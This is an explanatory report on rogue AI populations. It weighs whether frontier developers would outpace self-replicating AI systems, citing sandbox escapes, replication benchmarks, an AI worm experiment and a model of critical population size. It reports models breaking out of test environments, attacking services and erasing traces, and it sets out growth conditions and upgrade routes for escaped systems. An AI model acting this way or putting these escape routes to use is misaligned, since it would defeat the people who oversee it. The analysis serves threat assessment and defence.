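# Would frontier AI developers adapt faster than rogue AI populations, and how much do safety and reliability requirements slow the defence?

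## Rogue AI populations and the claim that developers would outpace them

A rogue AI population is a group of running AI systems that no person or organisation controls and that can add new members. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have worked on the possibility since 2023. By autumn 2026 the general news was covering it too. *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that researchers and other experts increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda.

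How much harm a rogue AI population could do depends partly on its competition. The most capable AI models come from a few frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some researchers expect these companies to stay ahead of any rogue population because they have the computing power to exploit each new training method first. Others answer that a developer has to test, secure and take responsibility for whatever it releases to protect people, while a rogue system has to do none of this. Both points can be true, so the answer depends on whether the developers' head start is longer than the delay these requirements cause.

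### What a rogue population is

Only running systems count as members of a rogue AI population, because model files stored on a disk do nothing. Somebody controls a system if they can stop or redirect it in practice, whether or not they legally own it. Populations gain members through self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, or of a model that carries on its task, on another machine.

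A rogue AI population could arise without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (AI systems that work through long tasks using software tools), describes one way this could happen. An organisation gives a job to an agent that turns out to be able to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. Its copies keep running after the job ends, though the organisation may believe it has retired them. Outsiders can still trace the actions of this "shadow population" to the organisation, which remains responsible for the copies but no longer oversees them.

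A single escaped system is a much smaller problem than a population, because whoever finds the machine it runs on can shut it down. Defenders facing a population have to find members faster than new ones appear. The loss rate is the fraction of the population that is shut down, cut off or runs out of resources in a given interval. Suppose 1,000 systems together add 80 new ones a month. At a monthly loss rate of 10%, there will be 980 after a month and the population is shrinking, while at 5% there will be 1,030 and it is growing. If members help one another, for instance by sharing money or warnings, a large population may survive conditions that would wipe out a small one. In that case, there is a critical size above which the population grows and below which it shrinks. Counting copies can mislead, since one large model may need many chips and a small one only part of a chip. A better measure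 of size is the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres.

Criminals already release software that spreads by itself, and they could build AI agents into it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which an agent begins to replicate on its own initiative, and notes that such an agent faces extra barriers. The difference matters a great deal for the response, because police can arrest a criminal gang's members and investigators can work with its motive. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a powerful rogue AI would be a new class of threat actor with unfamiliar motives, and might be impossible to deter or threaten, whereas defence planners have prepared for states and human groups.

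Reporting can easily blur the boundary. *Rogue AI*, a September 2026 commentary by Furze, includes among the season's "rogue" agents a swarm of open-source agents to which a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records. If people sent that swarm and could call it back, it was a crime committed with AI tools. It would become a rogue population only if its senders could no longer stop it and it kept replicating, as has happened with ordinary computer worms.

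Most discussion of rogue AI populations concerns copying a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. Weight files are very large, and copying them out of a developer's data centre is hard for current models. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an easier route, in which an agent copies only its notes and set-up and keeps sending queries to a model that somebody else hosts. A hosting company that recognises the traffic can cut the agent off, so this is a weak form of rogue population for as long as the agents need a commercial model. That dependence ends once they can do the same work with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

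### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News reports in 2026 used "going rogue" for several things. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four of them and writes that the first two have already happened, while the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

| Type of activity | What the AI system does | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Enters somebody's computer system without permission | Has happened |
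| Breaking out | Leaves the confined environment in which its operators placed it | Has happened |
| Full escape | Runs on computers outside its developer's control | Hypothetical |
| Insider infiltration | Works against an organisation from a trusted position within it | Hypothetical |

There is plenty of evidence that AI models can break into other systems and escape test environments. OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, after OpenAI set them a hacking challenge in a test (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also left test environments and reached the internet. An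 AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD says it is not an official view. Fortune (2026) reported a case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the traces.

None of this amounts to a rogue population. In the Hugging Face case, the agents reached other people's computers, but the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's machines, and a company can shut down what runs on its own machines once it notices the problem. It loses that ability only if the models fully escape. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* states that "there is no single off switch" after that, because the copies sit in many places and belong to nobody. Insider infiltration could also produce a hidden rogue population on the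 developer's own computers, which the developer could shut down but wouldn't know it needed to.

Some specialists object to the word "rogue". An interviewee in the Fortune article says that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, an interview with the cyber security professor Oli Buckley, similarly says that the models in the Hugging Face attack went there for information that might help them complete the test. This is a fair correction to headlines that imply rebellion. It also suggests that a full escape is less likely, since a system that breaks rules only to finish its assignment has less reason to set up a lasting existence elsewhere. But a population counts as rogue if it is out of control, whatever its motives. Copies that outlive their task because nobody can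 find them all meet that definition even if each is still, in some sense, following instructions.

### From twelve tasks to a threat model

The idea took its current shape in July 2023, when ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, proposed testing models for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines this as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The researchers built four simple agents from language models and tools and gave them 12 tasks, each part of what a self-sustaining agent would have to do. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones.

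Despite that result, the researchers wrote that their tests could not rule out the full set of abilities in the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models partway through training. They pictured that generation as having perhaps 100 times the effective computing power. They also expected that some further training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training had a different aim.

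The developers adopted their own versions of the idea. Anthropic's, as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), puts more emphasis on attack. It includes exploiting software flaws and deceiving people, as well as gathering resources and surviving unaided if no human intervenes to stop the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require safeguards. The 2025 paper also identifies a weakness in the original test, which scored parts of the process but never ran it from start to finish. Later experiments did achieve complete self-replication with language models, as the titles of both papers indicate. These experiments show that the copying step is achievable, but not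 whether the copies could earn enough to support themselves and stay hidden for months.

In November 2024 METR moved from the abilities to a threat model, which traces events from developers losing control of a model to a large population resisting shutdown, and estimates how large that population might become. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, stresses what would happen next. Copies that hide better or earn more money would displace the others, so the population would drift towards whatever helps it survive and spread, and at some stage humans could no longer restore control. This is a prediction from evolutionary reasoning, and no one has observed it happening. Selection of this kind also tends to be slower than deliberate engineering, which frontier developers do a great deal of.

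Adaptation therefore needs a wider meaning than it had in the 12-task paper of 2023, where it meant coping with an unfamiliar obstacle. In a contest between developers and rogue systems, it should cover any lasting gain in what a system or a population can do, whether from training, memory, selection among copies or switching to a better model. Switching takes little effort, since a rogue population could benefit from a new open-weight release without inventing anything.

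### Why developers might stay ahead

Several safety researchers thought autonomous replication was a useful yardstick but never found it very frightening as a scenario. They doubted that a rogue population could compete, because it would have to operate at the margins and dodge attempts to shut it down while improving as fast as companies with vastly more hardware. The full optimistic argument has four steps.

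1. Frontier developers hold far more computing power, talent and data than a rogue population could gather.
2. New learning paradigms reward exactly these resources.
3. So developers will adapt first whenever a new paradigm arrives.
4. So the defence, which can draw on the developers' best systems, stays ahead of the attack.

A learning paradigm is a general way of making AI systems more capable. The first to produce today's language models was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, came to prominence later. A third candidate is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use and stores the results in its notes or its weights. The term has broader and narrower uses. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi,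 Paskov and colleagues, includes both memory features, which are already widely used, and changes to the weights of a released model, which are still a research topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses the term only for changes to the weights. The broader sense suits this report's question better, because a rogue system can also adapt by keeping good notes.

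The first premise looks strong for the near future, partly because growth would make a rogue population easier to catch. A small population can hide but has little computing power, while a large one spends so much money that it starts to resemble a big criminal enterprise and can be caught in the same ways. The doubters reply that a population skilled enough at hacking could steal computing power it could never afford.

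The second premise is well supported for pretraining, because performance improves fairly predictably with computing power and only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. It is less obvious for continual learning. If a system can improve from its own experience on modest hardware, a giant training run becomes less valuable. But a company with hundreds of millions of users collects more experience in a day than a rogue population might in a year, which gives the company an advantage if it is allowed to use that experience.

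The third step also assumes that developers keep developing AI. If governments imposed a long pause because the risks had become too obvious, a rogue population would carry on while law-abiding companies stopped. Optimists answer that a world organised enough to halt its largest companies could also cut off rogue AIs' supply of chips. That may be so, but enforcing a pause at a few dozen data centres would be easier than searching every rented server in the world for rogue AIs.

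### Why a laboratory lead may not protect anyone

The counterargument disputes only the move from the third step to the fourth. A developer can have a capability first without yet having it at work on a hospital's computers. That second stage is defensive deployment, which means using an AI system, or the fixes it produces, to protect people and computers.

1. A developer that deploys a system for defence must meet requirements of safety, security and reliability.
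2. Meeting them takes time.
3. Rogue systems skip them.
4. So a lead in the laboratory may not become protection before the attack arrives.

Continual learning shows why the second premise could matter more as AI advances. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, current practice treats an AI system as fixed, so that a developer can assess its safety at release. A system that keeps learning will have changed by the following month, and the earlier test results may no longer describe it. Such a system is also hard to repair, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates. Operators can delete a harmful document that a model has looked up, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that it has absorbed into its weights. So even if a developer masters continual learning first, it might not be able to responsibly provide such a system to a power company for some time.

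The third premise needs a qualification. Rogue systems face a reliability test of a sort, because a bad update can disable the copies that install it, but they don't have to pass the test before acting. A population can try a change on fifty members, lose forty, and spread whatever worked in the remaining ten. A developer that tried an update on fifty hospitals and disabled the systems in forty would go out of business. This difference comes from who is harmed when an update fails, and it would persist even if developers had no regulators.

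The dispute is over which of two delays is longer. The capability lag, L, is the time between a developer having a capability and a rogue population having it. The deployment delay, D, is the time between a developer having a capability and that capability protecting the intended targets. For example, a developer might build a model that finds a new class of software flaw. If L is nine months and D is four, protection arrives five months before the rogue population catches up. If L is three months and D is seven, the targets are exposed for four months, even though the developer stays ahead throughout. The period of exposure is D − L when D is longer, and zero otherwise. The optimists' first three premises are claims about L, and the counterweight is a claim about D.

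Both D and L vary. D depends on the target. A cloud company may install a fix within hours, while a small town's water utility may take a year, and attackers can seek out the slower targets. L depends on how the rogue population gets the capability. Rediscovering a training method from scratch could take years, downloading an open-weight model that already has the capability takes an afternoon, and stealing the developer's own weights could bring L close to zero. A developer can also shorten both D and L by publishing a powerful model openly so that every defender can use it at once.

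## Estimating how large a rogue population could become

An estimate of a rogue population's size can sensibly start with computing power, because every member needs chips to run on, and somebody has to buy, rent or steal them. A population with a few dozen chips would trouble only the people whose machines it used, while one with millions would rival the frontier developers.

### Income and chips

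METR's 2024 estimate started with income. Criminals already make a great deal of money from business email fraud, tricking companies into paying them. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It then considered whether agents with no legal identity could turn the money into chips, and whether the authorities could find those chips. METR found no decisive barrier at either step, but its researchers disagreed about whether a population would grow past 10,000 H100-equivalents.

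The income would pay for roughly that number. Cloud companies rent out a pair of H100s for $5 to $8 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, so 10,000 H100s would cost between $220 million and $350 million a year. A very successful criminal operation could perhaps afford this, with little left over.

A rogue population of this size would still have far less computing power than a frontier developer. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. That implies about 40 million at the end of 2026, or 4,000 times the size of the rogue population debated at METR. It is harder to establish how much of this any one developer controls. A developer with a tenth of the stock would have 4 million H100-equivalents, 400 times as many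 as the rogue population. A developer with only a million would have 100 times as many. These numbers are rough, since the world total is a forecast from early 2025 and the one-tenth share is an assumption. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for the rogue population to match the developer.

The ratio overstates the developer's advantage. A company uses most of its computing power to serve customers and train new models, while a rogue population could use all of its computing power to survive and grow. If the developer with 4 million H100-equivalents gave 1% of them to defending other people's computers, the defence would have 40,000 against the rogue population's 10,000, a lead of 4 to 1 instead of 400 to 1.

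On the other hand, a rogue population would struggle to run the strongest models on its chips. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, such a model fills 2.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 32 of them, or four of the eight-chip servers that cloud companies commonly rent out. The 10,000 chips would therefore hold about 310 copies. Each copy could run many agents at once, so the number of agents might be far higher, but they would all depend on a few hundred sites, each of which could be discovered through its landlord, electricity supply or network connection.

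People who have debated this scenario disagree about how much that would help defenders. Some think police could do a good deal about the purchases, even if they can do little about the crimes. Others think that renting an eight-chip server is an ordinary transaction, and that a rule strict enough to keep rogue agents out would obstruct many legitimate firms. The second view seems right for a handful of servers but is less convincing for 10,000 chips, which would require over a thousand such rentals, all paid for with the proceeds of crime and kept up month after month.

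A rogue population could avoid most of this expense by running a smaller model on stolen computing power. One chip can run a model with around 30 billion parameters. The size of the population would then depend on how many suitable machines its members could break into and how often they managed to set up a working copy. Researchers have started to measure that success rate.

### Copying onto another server

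Earlier measurements covered only parts of self-replication. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to test whether AI models could obtain resources, copy out model weights, set themselves up on new computers and stay there. They tested five frontier models in 2025 and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

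In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first test that combined the break-in with the copying. The agent's only instruction was to get into a particular server and set up a complete working copy of a model there. An attempt succeeded only if the new copy answered queries. Palisade ran more than 1,000 trials, with no human help during a run. It made the targets easy by planting a single flaw in each, leaving out the defensive layers that a company would normally have, and giving the agent the target's address at the start.

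The closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, could not copy their own weights, so they copied the weights of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The results for the initial target are below.

| Model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
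| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% | 27% |

The paper reports the higher rates, which exclude runs where the model declined the task. That is reasonable for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. For closed models, the lower rates may better indicate what an ordinary user could get them to do. Neither column is very precise, because most of the rates are based on fewer than 50 runs.

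The change over time is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The best result among the open-weight models came from one of the smallest, which needs only a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 since the test, so the tested models are no longer the newest.

A population needs copies that can make further copies. Palisade also ran trials starting from machines that an agent had set up, and the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second target and 6% on a third. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model was given a single instruction and went through three successive servers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

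At about an hour per copy, with unlimited targets and no failures, a population could grow from one member to 10,000 in less than a day, so copying speed would not limit its growth. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, poorly defended and equipped with suitable chips. Few servers on the internet meet all three conditions, and the study did not test whether a model could find them.

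It also measured only the agents' ability to copy themselves, not their inclination, because the researchers told them to do it. According to the same paper, the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the success rate it measures rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts makes an accidental rogue population less likely for now, but somebody could still give the instruction on purpose and then lose control of the result.

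### Spreading through a network

Palisade's agents had one target at a time, so the results are little evidence of how a group of copies would behave when it could choose among many machines. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied this by building a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. They had an open-weight language model from 2025, running on one A100 GPU, work out how to attack each machine the worm encountered. They released the worm in an isolated imitation of a corporate network with 33 machines, ranging from servers to small internet-connected devices.

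The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and put a running copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Growing from one machine to 20.4 in a week takes a little over four doublings, and the network's small size must have slowed the later ones.

The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full access in only 44%. Most failures at that second stage came from mistakes in code the model had written. The worm still compromised the network because a failed attempt set it back very little, and another copy could always try again on a machine that had resisted. A rogue population would be hard to clear up for a similar reason. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies could retake machines that defenders had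 already cleaned.

The conditions favoured the worm in several ways. The researchers planted at least one known type of weakness on every machine, whereas many machines in a real network may have none that a model of this size could use. They also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself, after finding that the model made too many mistakes without them. With these tools, it succeeded in 88% of its attempts to copy itself onto a machine it had taken over. In the main experiment, the worm ran its language model on a shared pool of the researchers' own chips, because they had too few to equip every simulated network. Guan and colleagues accept that this may make the spreading speeds optimistic. In a separate test, the worm successfully set up the language model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

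In one respect the worm was weaker than it could have been, since its makers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide.

The study also shows why a count of infected machines can overstate the size of a population. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the language model. In a real outbreak, a copy on any of the other 28 would have to send its queries to one of those five. If defenders found and shut down all five, the remaining copies could no longer use the model, though they might be able to wait for a new host. On the open internet, machines with suitable chips are much rarer than five in 33.

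### Spreading without a data centre

That shortage would matter less if cheap household devices could run the models themselves. In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

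Two of Zhou and Freeman's experiments bear most directly on population size. In one, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The boxes could run the model together, although none had enough memory to do so alone. In the other, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one, with instructions to spread to the others and install a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller open-weight models could do many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

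Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that a group of 15 TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, a page of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. A million boxes in groups of 15 would produce about 26,000 tokens per second in total. Suppose that an H100 running the same model for many users at once could produce 1,000 tokens per second, which is a modest assumption. The million boxes would then match the output of 26 H100s. They would be extremely hard to get rid of, but they could not compete with a frontier developer.

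A rogue population would also take time to build up. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double over days. If it doubled every four days and lost no devices, it would grow from one device to about a million in 80 days.

Critics focused on the gap between the experiments and the headline. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the test "was engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another complaint, that the controlling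 model did not run on the devices it was spreading to.

The objection about the orders to spread matters little because, as noted above, a person can give such orders. The missing passwords matter more. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound because of them, and how far real spread would fall below that bound depends on how many real devices are that badly secured. The most serious problem is the location of the controlling model. The experiments showed that a large model could manage the spreading and that a smaller one could run on the cheap hardware, but they did not show any one model doing both. The researchers concede this, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

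Saxton's trial suggests that the smallest models still need to improve a lot. He put a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is an anecdote about a model far smaller than the ones Anthropic tested, but a replicator running on a single cheap device would need a model closer to this size.

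Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judged the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary worms have been taking over neglected devices for many years. Unlike them, an AI worm can deal with machines its makers never planned for. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

### Growth against loss

The size of a population depends on how many members disappear as well as on success rates like these. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) combines additions and losses using a method borrowed from ecology. It counts a controlling agent and its helpers as one member, and excludes any system that cannot help to add others.

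The model divides time into intervals, each as long as one attempt to add members. The population has N members and loses a fraction μ of them in each interval. In the simple case, every member works alone and has a probability q of succeeding, and each success adds κ new members on average. The population then gains κqN members per interval and loses μN, so it grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller, whatever its size.

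The smallest Qwen model succeeded in 33% of its attempts in Palisade's test. With one new member per success and an hour per attempt, defenders would have to remove a third of the population every hour to hold it steady, which nobody could do. But Palisade had given the model an easy target. If finding and entering a real target worked only once in a thousand attempts, removing 0.1% of the population an hour, or about 2.4% a day, would be enough to stop the growth. A rogue population's prospects therefore depend heavily on how often models can find and enter real targets, which no one has measured.

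Cooperation changes this arithmetic. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. When animals help one another in this way, a species can have a minimum size below which it dies out, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI systems that work together on one shared attempt. The chance of success, p(N), now rises with the number of members, and a success adds κN members because everyone can use the opening. The growth of the population per interval becomes

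N(κp(N) − μ)

They also needed a formula for p(N). To get one, they treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that have failed so far, but it also multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Depth therefore increases only with the logarithm of the work. If N members can do N times the work of one, the probability of failure falls as a power of N:

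p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)·N^(−β)

Here p₁ is the success rate of a single member. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

### The critical population size

A population stands still when additions equal losses, which happens when κp(N) = μ. Putting in the formula for p(N) gives

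(1 − p₁)·N^(−β) = 1 − μ/κ

and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The formula has a solution only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise losses outweigh additions even when every attempt succeeds.

Suppose a single member has a success rate of 5%, the collaboration gain is 0.05, and κ = 1, so that a successful attempt doubles the population before losses. The success rate is then p(N) = 1 − 0.95·N^(−0.05). Cooperation is weak in this case, since doubling the number of members removes only about 3% of the remaining failures. With a loss rate of 20%, the critical size is (0.95/0.8)^20, or about 31. Other loss rates give the following critical sizes.

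| Loss rate per interval | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 30% | 449 |
| 40% | about 9,800 |
| 50% | about 376,000 |

In this example, each additional ten percentage points of losses raises the threshold by a factor of at least ten, and that factor grows with each step. If the real world works similarly, modest improvements in finding and shutting down rogue systems would raise the threshold greatly. More capable members would lower it. If a single member succeeded 10% of the time instead of 5%, every threshold except the smallest would fall by about two-thirds.

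Growth just above the threshold is slow. At a 20% loss rate, a population of 100 has a success rate of 24.5%, so it grows by 4.5% per interval on average and would take about 16 intervals to double at that pace. A population of 1,000 grows by 12.7% per interval and would double in about six intervals. Defenders would have the most time to act while the population was small, but it would also be hardest to detect then.

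The thresholds depend heavily on β, and there is little evidence about its value. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With a loss rate of 30% and the other numbers as before, the critical size is about 200,000 at the lower value and 84 at the higher one. On a test of finding information on the web, β was higher, at 0.113 to 0.328. Each fit rests on three data points, and neither test involved adding members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka treat the exercise as a check that their formula is not obviously wrong, and they say the theory is a toy model, not a source of precise predictions.

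The thresholds in the table look too low, because the growth formula averages over many possible populations, and that average can be misleading when everything depends on one shared attempt. In the earlier example of 100 members with a 20% loss rate, the attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time and leaves 180 members at the end of the interval. Otherwise, 80 remain. The average is 104.5, so the population grows on average. But over four intervals, the most likely mixture is one success and three failures, which turns 100 members into 92. A few lucky populations grow very large and raise the average, while the typical one shrinks. For the typical population to grow as well, it would need about 224 members at a 20% loss rate, not 31, and about 10,500 at a 30% loss rate, not 449. A population could depend less on luck by splitting into groups that try separately, but each group would then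 be smaller and less likely to succeed.

### A steady supply of new escapees

These estimates assume that no new AI systems join the population from outside. In practice, a developer might lose control of systems repeatedly, or careless users might keep leaving agents running. Even a population that cannot sustain itself will persist if new systems keep joining it.

Suppose a rogue population loses 10% of its members per interval and gains 50 new escapees. It settles at 50/0.1 = 500 members, where losses equal arrivals. A population of 200 would grow, because it would lose only 20 members per interval, and a population of 1,000 would shrink, because it would lose 100. Starting from nothing, the population would reach 326 members after ten intervals and then approach 500 gradually. If developers halved the number of escapes, it would settle at 250. Doubling the loss rate to 20% would have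 the same effect.

A leak is more dangerous if the members cooperate, because it can lift a population over its critical size. In the worked example with a 30% loss rate, a population of 10 shrinks by about 1.5 members per interval. The shrinkage peaks at 5.9 per interval, at around 160 members, and falls to zero at 449. A steady leak of six escapees per interval would therefore eventually carry the population past 449, after which it would grow without further leaks. A single escape of 100 systems would probably die out, because it would be well below that threshold. At a 40% loss rate, it would take a leak of 111 per interval to carry the population past its critical size. These figures are averages, and chance could still change the outcome, as before, but they show why a series of small escapes could matter more than one large one.

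### Where the model could go wrong

In the model, a large population can grow indefinitely because each success adds the same number of new members per existing member. Real populations would run short of machines. Palisade's point that suitable servers are scarce suggests this could happen early for any population that needs data-centre chips. In the model, κ would then fall as N rose, and growth would stop once κp(N) dropped to the loss rate.

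The loss rate probably wouldn't stay constant either, because a larger population is easier to catch. To see roughly how strong this effect must be to stop the growth, suppose that in the worked example the loss rate is 20% for a population of 31 and rises by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. At 310 members the loss rate is 30% and the success rate is 28.7%, so the population shrinks back towards 31. If the loss rate rises by only five points each time, the population keeps growing for a long while. Nobody knows which increase is closer to the truth. It will also depend on defenders, since a larger population is easier to catch only if they are looking for it.

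Losses may also come in batches. In the formula, a fixed fraction of members disappears in each interval, but members that share a hosting company, a software flaw or a model could all disappear together. This would help defenders more than the average loss rate suggests, because one large loss could push a population back below its critical size. A population spread across many kinds of machine would be harder to shrink this way.

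Cooperation could also be less useful than the formula assumes, because members may repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 has a 10% success rate, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. If useful work grows in proportion to the number of members, the critical size is about 463. If it grows more slowly, as N^0.72, the critical size rises to about 1,714. If all members must go through a shared bottleneck, the critical size is 550 for one plausible setting, but with a slightly lower β no population of any size can grow. If crowding makes large groups worse at the task, growth is possible only between 761 and 2,610 members, though a population could avoid the crowding by splitting up.

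Most of the measurements that would settle these questions are missing. The wider evidence suggests that larger groups of agents perform better. In one study of software tasks, success rates rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. For hacking, however, the public data that Crawley and Tanaka found stops at 16 agents, while OpenAI has already run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to increase the size of such groups gradually and measure, in a controlled environment, how a group's ability to add members changes as it grows. A developer that tests populations of only up to 16 agents could find that they reliably die out, without learning whether a population of 500 of the same agents would too.

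## How rogue systems could improve without a large training budget

The growth estimates above assumed that members' abilities stay fixed, but members would improve, and even a modest improvement would lower the critical population size. A rogue population could hardly afford the training runs that produce frontier models, but it would have four cheaper ways to improve. It could switch to better open-weight models, keep and share notes, train a downloaded model a little further, or change through selection, in which the variants that spread best become common.

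### Switching to a better model

Switching to an open-weight model is cheap because its developer has already paid for the training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in late July 2026, takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. It would download in about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running it costs more, because the weights alone fill 18 H100s. In practice that means renting three eight-chip servers, for $60 to $96 an hour at the cloud prices used earlier. A population with 10,000 H100s could run about 400 copies.

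A population could therefore change models within days of a release. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from a well-known forecast, a frontier model's weights leak and the model quickly replaces most of the rogue AIs then running. Nothing in this part of the scenario requires unusual skill.

When a member swaps its weights for a new model's, the new model may refuse the work, as the larger Qwen model often did in Palisade's test. The swap also loses any aims that existed only in the old weights, though aims written in the member's notes survive if the new model follows them.

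The main limit is that a rogue population can download only what companies publish. For this route, L is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

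Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research organisation's own estimates for general ability and some particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute has measured hacking separately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

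| What the comparison covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, several flagship releases since 2024 | 2–6 months | Raschka |
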